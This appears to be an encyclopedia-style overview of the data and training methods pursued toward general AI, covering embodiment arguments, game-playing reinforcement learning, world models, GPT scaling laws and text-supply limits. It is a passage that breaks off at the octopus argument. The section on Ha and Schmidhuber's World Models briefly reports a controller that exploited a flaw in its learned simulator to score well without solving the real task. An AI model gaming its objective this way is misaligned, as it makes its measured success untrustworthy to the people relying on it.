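# Training modalities and data sources pursued as routes to general AI

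## What a training modality is and what it means to call one a route

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that can do, or quickly learn, most intellectual tasks that people can do. Current candidates are neural networks, which are programs with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. Developers must choose the examples, and most large developers begin with text and code from the web. Others begin with video, robots, several media at once, or games and simulated worlds where a program learns by trial and error. Some of them doubt that text can lead to general AI at all.

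A modality is a kind of signal that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound, video or robot actions. A data source is where the examples come from. The two are distinct because video can come from a film archive, a head-mounted camera or a game engine, and a single web page can supply both text and pictures. Calling either one a route adds a claim about what order to go in. *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, an essay from Odyssey, a company that builds interactive video models, calls such models "a route to general multimodal AI". That phrase combines a modality, a source, a training method and a prediction about where they lead.

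### One falling glass, four records

Suppose a robot arm, clearing a table, nudges a glass over the edge and the glass breaks on the floor.

The sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke" identifies the objects, puts two events in order and gives the outcome. A longer sentence could add facts that no camera records, such as that the glass was a wedding present or that it would have survived on carpet. The original sentence omits the height, the shape, the speed, the sound and where the pieces went. It also omits whatever a writer finds too obvious to mention, such as that the glass moved down rather than up.

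A photograph of a glass halfway through its fall shows the shape, colour and position of the glass, table and floor at one instant. It does not show which way the glass is moving, because somebody might have thrown it upwards.

The glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table 75 centimetres high, or about twelve frames of video at thirty frames a second. Those frames show its acceleration, and another second or two of footage shows the impact and the spread of the shards. The video does not record the weight of the glass or the force that set it moving, and if the arm is out of shot, it does not show the cause either. It also does not show what would have happened if the arm had stopped a centimetre earlier.

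The robot's sensor log is a time-stamped record of joint angles, motor commands and the force at the gripper. Unlike the other three records, it pairs an action with what followed. But without a camera, it records almost nothing after the glass leaves the gripper. It also doesn't identify the object as a glass, and its numbers are specific to this arm. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the roboticist Martin Hebert gives a similar list for picking up a coffee mug: the geometry, the movement of the hand, and the contact with the cup.

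*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, borrows two terms from robotics. The state is the complete description of a situation, covering every object and its position, velocity and properties. An observation is the partial view an agent receives. All four records of the glass are observations of the same state.

A system trained on one modality can learn things that a single record in that modality leaves out. The web, for example, contains physics textbooks, insurance claims and many stories about broken glasses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems against human mental abilities, includes the question of what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, and gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, full marks for commonsense. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋,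 2026), a Chinese magazine article on rivals to language models, opens with nearly the same question. In its example, a chatbot explains potential energy and stress waves at length, while a child of five or six says that the glass broke. This is weak evidence that the chatbot lacks understanding, since both answers are right and length is a matter of style. A harder test would require something other than a description, such as catching the glass.

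### From records to training

Before training, software cuts each record into tokens, the units a model receives in sequence. The sentence about the glass becomes roughly ten tokens, because a text token is a word or a piece of one. A common method for images divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16, which makes 196 tokens. Twelve video frames of that size make 2,352 tokens before any compression. For a robot arm, engineers can divide the range of each joint into, say, 256 steps and write a movement as a few step numbers.

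Splitting text into tokens loses information. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing AI systems, points to the trouble language models have with spelling. It also treats text as a modality of its own for these systems. People read text through another sense, by seeing print or touching braille, whereas a language model takes in the tokens directly.

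Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives part of a record and predicts the next or missing part, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the correct part a higher probability. For example, if the record says "The glass fell off the table and broke", training makes "broke" more probable after "and", and makes words like "sang" less probable. For text, training minimizes the sum, over all tokens, of −log p(token | earlier tokens), so a confident wrong guess adds the most to the sum. People don't have to label the data because the correct answers are already in the record.

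Inside the network, the input becomes a latent representation, a set of numbers that encodes the input and drops much of the raw detail. A video model can therefore predict either the pixels of the coming frames or only their latent representation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own company, prefers predicting the latent representation. 蒋 explains LeCun's reason with the example of a person who imagines a glass shattering but does not work out where each shard lands.

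In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a program or a person scores the result, and actions that earned more reward become more likely. A robot arm that loses points for every glass it breaks will, over many trials, break fewer. The data depend on what the learner does, so they change as it improves. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, base their main distinction on who selects the data. They call training "passive" when someone other than the learner does, whatever the medium. By that definition, training on web text or film archives is passive, and so is training on most robot demonstrations, because a human operator chose the actions they contain.

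### Where the data come from

| Data source | What it supplies | Who collects it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and code | Facts, explanations, arguments, working programs | People write it for other readers; developers copy, license and filter it | Filtering, licences, legal disputes |
| Image-text pairs | What named things look like | Publishers and web users caption pictures; developers match and clean the pairs | Captions that are wrong or cover little of the picture |
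| Video | Motion, the order of events, often sound | Film-makers, uploaders and fixed cameras | Storage and computing; footage rarely includes the actions behind it |
| Game and screen recordings | Video of a person at work in software, sometimes with key presses and mouse movements | Players, paid contractors, office staff | Obtaining the key presses; a narrow range of worlds |
| Teleoperation (a person steering a robot remotely) | Camera images and joint readings, paired with actions | Operators at robot companies and laboratories | Robots, and at least an hour of labour for each hour of data |
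| Simulation | Many cheap trials, the exact state, harmless failures | Engineers build the scenes; computers run them | Building the scenes; behaviour that differs from reality |
| The model's own attempts | Successes and failures at the model's present level of skill | The model, in a setting that developers build | Computing for many trials; a score that the model cannot cheat |

The last row is a source without a fixed modality. A model's attempts may be written proofs, mouse clicks or grasps with a gripper.

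Text looks cheap partly because millions of people have already written it for their own reasons, so a developer pays only to gather it. Teleoperation data exists only if the developer, or someone like it, pays for each hour of recording. World Labs describes the resulting imbalance within its own field, where systems that generate video have abundant internet footage, while those that need explicit 3D data or robot demonstrations face acute shortages.

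### Necessary, sufficient, or the cheapest start

People who recommend a modality may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

Calling a modality necessary means claiming that no system can become general without it. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* makes this kind of argument against relying on symbols, noting that a person can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot use them to sweep a floor or drive a car. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute all consider world models (roughly, internal models that predict how surroundings change) essential. Their claim is about what the finished system must contain. It supports a claim about modality only if text alone cannot produce such a model, which is disputed. Burnell and colleagues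 think a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, though each extra one probably helps.

Sufficiency is the claim that enough data of one kind, with enough computing, would produce general AI. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) says that the investors behind language models are betting that superhuman AI could emerge from patterns in language at sufficient scale. He disagrees, citing young children as evidence that intelligence involves far more than language. Danijar Hafner, who led a DeepMind project that trained a system on recordings of the game Minecraft, makes a similar claim about world models. He says in 蒋's article that a system able to represent the rules of the world would already be very close to general AI. In the same article, Tenenbaum doubts that scaling up world models would reproduce the richness of human thought, and Melanie Mitchell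 of the Santa Fe Institute says that many other dimensions would be missing.

The third claim is about money and time. A developer can start with text because it is plentiful, while granting that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Pezzulo and colleagues say that many robot controllers are built on language models because language datasets are larger than those for any other modality, and the regularities in them help with later learning. They add that humans develop in the opposite order, since children first acquire a model of the world by acting in it and then build language on that model. This difference is not by itself an objection to starting with text, because infants can't learn from a large text archive as a model can. It becomes one if relying on text early makes the later stages harder, because the developer has to count the money and time spent on every stage.

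A chatbot's inability to fold laundry, a popular example, is evidence that text alone is not enough for general AI, but not that text is a bad starting point. If a robot works well after pretraining on text, that does not mean text is necessary, because another starting point might have worked as well.

### Which tasks count as general

Necessity also depends on the goal. The argument about sweeping floors settles the matter only if general AI has to sweep floors.

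In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, another DeepMind framework, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge behind some purely mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or motors. They score ten abilities, including vision and hearing, at ten per cent each. A text-only system would therefore lose at least a fifth of the score, but a system without a body could in principle get full marks.

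At the other end, *Physical AI* (2026) defines "Physical AGI" by reliable action on unfamiliar real-world problems, at a level comparable to capable humans. The forecasting site Metaculus also includes a physical task in its question about the "first general AI system", reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The system must assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable hardware and written instructions. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which lacks that requirement, shows a median forecast of November 2027, compared with June 2033 for the question that includes it. The two questions also differ in other conditions, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the assembly requirement.

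If the definition of general AI counts only intellectual work, robot data are useful only if training on them improves performance on something else, such as spatial reasoning. If the definition includes physical work, some experience of acting is hard to avoid, and the remaining questions are how much is needed and when. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions in AGI research, calls the choice of definition value-laden because it reflects a view of which tasks are worth something. The paper quotes OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a phrase that does not specify whether jobs such as plumbing and nursing count.

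### What "world model" can mean

Much of the case against starting with text depends on the idea of a world model, a term with at least three uses. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* reports that the term is used for models of hidden dynamics, video predictors, and predictive structure implicit in large robot controllers. Mitchell complains in 蒋's article that it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks.

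In the sense closest to the term's history in reinforcement learning, a world model is a predictor that an agent consults before it acts. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as p(s′, o′, r | s, a), the probability of the next latent state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current latent state s and an action a. For the robot at the table, s might encode where the glass stands and a might be a sideways movement of five centimetres. The robot predicts the results of several movements, compares them with its goal and carries out the best movement. Some versions skip the observation and predict only in latent form. *Grounded World Model* (2026) does so in a space shared by video and language, so a planner can score a predicted future against a written goal.

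The term also covers generators of video or of playable scenes, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which produces frames in real time as a user moves around. Their output is for people to look at, and World Labs cautions that it can be flawless from one viewpoint and incoherent from another. A generator can also be used for planning, but *LaLa-World* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation, because the model must generate the future again in full visual detail for every candidate action. Developers of latent predictors report faster planning, though the paper warns that those comparisons mix systems with different encoders, sizes and training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) treats whether a model takes actions into account as separate from whether it predicts pixels or latent features, with passive and action-conditioned models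 of both kinds.

The remaining use concerns knowledge inside a network that nobody designed as a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a test that looks for a simple function, typically a linear one, that recovers some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. If a language model is reading a story about our glass, such a function might recover whether the glass is still whole at that point. The fact counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the raw input. The test does not require any ability to simulate actions. A model trained on text alone could pass it, and Li et al. note that a Genie-style generator might not contain a world model in their sense.

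### What it would mean for the routes to converge

A common prediction is that the starting point will not matter much because the routes will converge. Convergence can mean different things. Networks trained on different data might form similar latent representations, such as by placing "glass" close to "cup" and far from "dog" whether they learned from captions or from film. They might develop similar abilities and pass the same tests. Or their builders might settle on similar designs.

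Two systems can have similar abilities but work differently inside. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table; its answers would match those of a program that represents the game. 蒋 describes a less artificial case, a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The model produced sensible routes on ordinary trips, where no one could have told it apart from a system with a map, but it did badly when the researchers imposed detours.

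World Labs expects a single model to render scenes, simulate them and plan actions, because it thinks all three draw on largely the same knowledge. On this view, a model that understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup, predict what a push will do and guide a hand to it. Its examples are robot controllers built on pretrained video generators, and its own product Marble, which outputs both a scene to look at and the solid shapes that a physics engine needs. These examples show shared design, but designs can converge for convenience, such as when a good pretrained component is available. The essay includes no measurements of latent representations to support the further claim that the three tasks share knowledge.

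## 1950 to 2020: reasoning, bodies and games as first starting points

In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He ended the paper with two ways to start. One was an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that people should try both.

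Turing estimated that programming an adult mind directly might take sixty people fifty years. He preferred to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educate it. Rewards and punishments would be part of that education, but teaching through them alone would be slow, because the pupil could not receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore also wanted a language for giving the machine orders.

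*Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI with bodies, traces the idea that intelligence is inherently linked to physical experience to Turing. Turing's paper doesn't support that reading, because he treated good senses as one option rather than a requirement. He expected the machine to lack legs and possibly eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

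### The case for starting with bodies

For the next few decades, most AI research focused more on abstract tasks like chess than on giving machines sense organs. By 1965 programs could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the results were a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

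In 1988, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that the longer evolution has worked on a skill, the better organized it is and the harder it is to reproduce. By his account, evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving sight and movement, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand on abstract thought. He concluded that reasoning is the easy part, and that it feels hard only because people are bad at it. He estimated that the part AI had successfully imitated was about one millionth of the problem.

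He therefore planned to build machines that see and move, and to add abilities in roughly the order in which animals acquired them. The abstract of *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990) calls this "one of the best ways of arriving at general artificial intelligence". The plan does not follow from the two premises alone, because they concern which skills are hard, and a developer could agree with both and still leave the hard skills until last. Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to go on perfecting reasoning separately, and engineers to join the two lines of work in the 2030s.

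In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, but writing is less than 5,000 years old. If the time evolution took reflects the difficulty, he argued, then language and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He concluded that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis.

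Brooks's robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from desks. It had no central plan, and the modules that produced its behaviour did not send each other messages. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search for a can. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so a robot should look again rather than rely on an internal description that may be out of date.

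Brooks also considers that evolution may have sped up because it had discovered symbols, in which case AI researchers can skip the slow early part. He replies that robots built on symbols performed worse than his own. But that comparison covers only getting around a building, where an approach built on sensing should do well. It doesn't show whether a robot like Herbert is any closer to reasoning than a chess program is to picking up a can. Brooks more or less concedes this when he writes that both camps have only "vague hopes" of generalizing.

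Engineers wrote Herbert's behaviours by hand, and Brooks lists automating that work among the unsolved problems. The robots had bodies and sensors but almost no training data in today's sense. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned to change that by building a robot with sight, hearing and hands. It would learn to "think" by building on bodily experience and progressing to more abstract tasks. Feng and colleagues credit the resulting Cog project with humanoids capable of developmental learning, imitation and social interaction, but these abilities still fall far short of abstract reasoning.

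### The dictionary argument

Moravec and Brooks argued from difficulty. In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad made a separate argument about meaning in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He compares a purely symbolic program to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, which defines each unknown word with other unknown words. He thinks this would be impossible. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult rather than impossible, he says, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world.

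Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

- A symbol system handles its symbols only by their shape, according to rules.
- Inside such a system, every symbol leads only to further symbols.
- A thinker's words have meaning for the thinker, and do not depend on an outside reader to interpret them.
- So a thinker must connect at least some of its symbols to things by means other than symbols.

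Harnad's proposed connection starts with the senses. A system stores copies of its sensory input and learns which features reliably distinguish, say, horses from everything that might be confused with a horse. It attaches the name "horse" to those features. If it learns "stripes" in the same way, someone can tell it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it can recognize the first zebra it sees. The word "zebra" is then connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes".

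The zebra example narrows Harnad's argument, because it shows that only an elementary set of words needs a direct link to the senses and that a system can acquire the rest through language. Harnad did insist that the grounded words come first, writing that there is "really only one viable route from sense to symbols: from the ground up". But his target was a system of explicit rules. He held that neural networks were not symbol systems, and he proposed them as the mechanism for learning to detect horses. Whether his argument also applies to a neural network trained on text alone is therefore a separate question, which researchers took up after 2018.

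### Games and the model's own attempts

In the 2010s, several laboratories returned to games, now with neural networks and reinforcement learning. A game provides a score and allows as many harmless trials as a developer can afford to run. Researchers can also test a system's generality by changing the game.

DeepMind's DQN, published in *Nature* in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games. Its input was the screen, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, with four frames at a time so that motion was visible. The network estimated Q(s, a), the total future score expected after taking action a in situation s. After each move, training moved that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the points just earned, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later points count for less. After about 38 days of play per game,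 DQN reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. This illustrates Turing's point about rewards, since DQN had none to learn from in that game.

DeepMind's claim to generality was that the same design and settings worked for every game. But DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each one, so skill at Breakout did not carry over to Pong.

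OpenAI tried to address this weakness with Universe, released in December 2016. It gave a program the pixels of a computer screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse, and connected it to more than a thousand games and web tasks. OpenAI hoped that one agent would draw on experience across all of them to quickly master an unfamiliar one. Agents did learn individual racing games, but OpenAI retired Universe in 2018 without having shown an agent that could do this. Universe ran in real time, which made trials slow, and an agent that presses keys at random on a web page rarely earns a reward.

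Its replacement, Gym Retro, did yield a measurement of transfer. OpenAI's researchers trained agents on some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games and tested them on others. One standard learning method averaged about 1,500 points on the new levels when it started from scratch, and about 3,100 after practice on the training levels. People who had practised for two hours averaged about 7,400. Practice improved the agents' scores on new levels, but they remained far below people's, and all the levels came from one series with the same character and controls.

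DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) was the fullest test of Turing's suggestion about chess. It began with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and played against itself, 44 million times for chess. Its network took a position and produced move probabilities p and a predicted result v. A search program used these to look ahead and produce better move probabilities, π. Training minimized (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights, where z was the actual result of the game. The network thus learned to predict the search's output, which made the next search stronger. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

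Again the same method worked for different games, but each game needed its own trained network. The chess network could hardly have transferred to other tasks, because it took in only chess positions and produced only chess moves, so it had no way to receive a sentence or a photograph. AlphaZero's search also relied on exact rules, which few activities outside board games have. AlphaZero mastered chess without any of the knowledge that Turing hoped a machine would build up by starting with the game.

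OpenAI Five (2019) played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part. A match lasts around 45 minutes. The system received the state of the game as thousands of numbers rather than reading the screen. Over ten months it played the equivalent of 45,000 years, mostly against its current self and sometimes against older versions. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, by two games to none, and it then won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games against the public. All of this play was limited to 17 of the game's more than one hundred playable characters. OpenAI used the same training code, though not the skill learned from Dota 2, to train a robot hand.

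### Learning to predict the game first

These systems needed enormous numbers of trials. People need far fewer, probably in part because they can imagine what an action will do. Moravec predicted in 1991 that robots of the 2020s would rehearse a task in a simulated kitchen to avoid, for example, hitting a real cabinet with an elbow. He expected a large community of patient researchers to build the simulators. In David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's paper *World Models* (2018), a neural network instead learned a simulator from recordings.

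Their clearest demonstration used a scene from the game Doom in which the player moves sideways to dodge fireballs. They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. Without using the score, one network learned to compress each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 64 numbers, from which it could approximately redraw the frame.

Another network, with a memory of what had happened so far, learned to predict the next set of 64 numbers from the current set and the player's action. Because a monster might or might not fire, the network produced a probability distribution over possible next states. It also predicted whether the player would die. The researchers could then simulate the game without running it, by drawing a next state from the prediction, feeding it back into the network and repeating.

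The controller, which chose the actions, had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. It multiplied the compressed frame and the memory by these numbers and moved left or right according to the result. The researchers found the numbers by trying many sets, then keeping and varying those that helped the controller survive longest. All of these trials took place inside the predictions. In the real game, the controller then survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 required to solve the task.

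When Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned model's predictions less random, the controller survived for 2,086 of 2,100 steps inside them but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random. It had found a flaw in the model, where the monsters did not shoot. Extra randomness made the flaw harder to exploit. In their other experiment, a car-racing game, the controller used the learned features but practised in the actual game. The paper therefore established that training inside learned predictions can work for one simple scene, provided that random play reveals most of what matters there. For harder worlds, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested alternating between acting and retraining the model, but left this to future work.

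### The robot hand and the end of OpenAI's first robotics team

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a human-like robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm chose which face to turn, and a neural network controlled the five fingers to turn the faces and reorient the cube without dropping it.

OpenAI trained the network entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the training program varied the simulated world. It started with a single setting for the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other properties, then widened each range as the network's performance improved. A network that could handle all these variations had a reasonable chance of working on the real hand too. The method worked surprisingly well in some respects, and the hand kept going when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied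 two fingers together.

The success rates were lower than the videos suggested. OpenAI reported success on 60 per cent of scrambles that needed 15 face turns and 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles, which need 26. These figures are rough because they come from only ten trials. The cube in the best-performing setup also contained sensors that reported the positions of its faces. The result was good evidence that simulated practice can transfer to a real robot, but it covered only one object and one hand, and gave little reason to expect the same network to manage a different task, such as tying a shoelace.

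OpenAI wound down its robotics team in 2020. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said that robot data was limited and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. The company turned increasingly to large language models trained on human-written text, although it formed another robotics team in 2024. Zaremba's reasons don't conflict with what Moravec and Brooks said about the difficulty of perception, and the work on the robot hand, if anything, supported their view.

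By then many researchers believed that reinforcement learning could reach expert level wherever there was a fast simulator and a clear score, and that the supply of data would decide which tasks came next. Results in games supported the first belief fairly well. Nobody had run the comparison that would settle where to start. Brooks's robots had not progressed from moving about to abstract thought, and AlphaZero could not use what it learned in chess for anything else. Some groups had taught agents to follow simple instructions in simulated rooms, a small version of Turing's other proposal, but no one had yet tested at scale whether first training a network on a large part of the web's text would help it learn to see, play or move.

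## 2018 onwards: learning from text

In June 2018 OpenAI released GPT, a network trained to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. After a little further training on each task, it beat the best specialised systems on nine of twelve language tests. Those systems had mostly learned from examples that people had labelled for one purpose. GPT learned mostly from ordinary prose, and the web held far more of it than anyone had tried to use.

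### What predicting one sentence rewards

An example is the sentence "While Ben was out in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, Ana moved his three keys and her own two from the drawer to a tin, five keys in all, so when he came home he looked for his in the drawer."

In pretraining, the model predicts "Ben" from "While", "was" from "While Ben", and so on to the end of the sentence. A transformer, the network design behind GPT and its successors, makes all these predictions at once, basing each one only on the tokens that come before the predicted token. The model therefore gets nearly fifty training examples from the sentence.

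Grammar and stock phrases are enough to predict most of them. But "Portugal" requires a fact, and "five" requires addition. The last "drawer" is harder, because the keys are in the tin and Ben doesn't know it. A model that keeps track of the keys but not of Ben's beliefs should favour "tin". If it gives "drawer" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts the loss to about 0.22. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the larger example of a detective novel that ends with the culprit's name, which a reader has to follow the plot to predict well.

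This shows that such knowledge helps with prediction, but a model may be able to make the same prediction in a simpler way. The word "drawer" has already appeared in the sentence, and stories about someone moving an object behind another person's back are a standard psychology test with many versions online. A model could copy the pattern without representing anyone's beliefs, and researchers need experiments to find out which it does.

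### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 followed in 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on text from about eight million web pages. It could perform some tasks without any training on them. When researchers typed "TL;DR:" after an article, GPT-2 continued with a rough summary, because web users write summaries after those letters. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. It answered only 4 per cent of questions correctly on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

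GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported a CoQA score of 81.5, again with no training on the task. They also tested what they called in-context learning. For example, a user writes a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model continues with the French without any change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0 per cent after one example and 71.2 per cent after several. The last score equalled or exceeded those of all systems trained on the task that, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up.

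DQN and AlphaZero needed a new network for every game, whereas GPT-3 used one network for translation, trivia, arithmetic and unscrambling words. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, and on most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size. This persuaded many researchers that more text and larger networks would produce more general systems. GPT-3 still did poorly at judging whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that it had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

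### The scaling law

If larger models are better, a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to decide how to divide it between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind to find out. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token, with lower values meaning better prediction.
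- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. 406.4 divided by (7 × 10^10)^0.34 is about 0.083, and 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 is about 0.163. The predicted loss is therefore 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. That loss means the uncertainty about each token is, on average, about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

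DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was trained with about the same amount of computing as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and used only 300 billion tokens. The same formula gives it a loss of about 1.99, which is 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. A small change in average loss can accompany a large change in ability, probably because most tokens are easy to predict and the difference is concentrated in the few that need knowledge or reasoning. The law predicts average loss but not which abilities will improve.

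The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which put Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the fit worse. The predicted loss barely changes, but the part due to limited text falls from 0.163 to about 0.075, so more text alone could improve a model like Chinchilla by less than half as much as the original constants implied.

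The refit also removed a contradiction. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla, which its other two methods supported. Besiroglu and colleagues also got about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio holds even when the recorded model sizes are substantially wrong. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often go far beyond it on purpose, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

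### How much text is left

Under this rule, ten times more computing requires about three times more text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared that demand with the supply. They multiplied about 250 billion web pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a supply of about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

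Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10 to 40 per cent of web text remains useful after filtering, and that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having up to five times as much text. These adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving a stock equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the trend predicts. The forecast covers only public text written by people, not private messages, company documents or text generated by models.

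Developers stretch the supply of text by filtering it better, buying licences, extracting text from scanned documents, adding computer code and having models rewrite existing text. While preparing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared training ten times on the same factual articles with training once on ten different rewrites of them. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions was about 24 per cent with repetition and 29 per cent with rewriting. Rewriting made the facts easier to learn but added no new ones. New knowledge has to come from other sources, such as problems with checkable answers, which developers now use to train models by rewarding correct answers.

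Images and video are another source of data. Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Together they would enlarge the stock only about fourfold, so the case for using them depends less on quantity than on whether they contain something that text lacks.

### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that networks like GPT-2 could not learn meaning from text alone, no matter how much of it they were trained on. Harnad had made a related argument about programs with explicit rules.

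They call the observable part of language, such as ink marks, sounds or bytes, its form. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn the other side of that relation.

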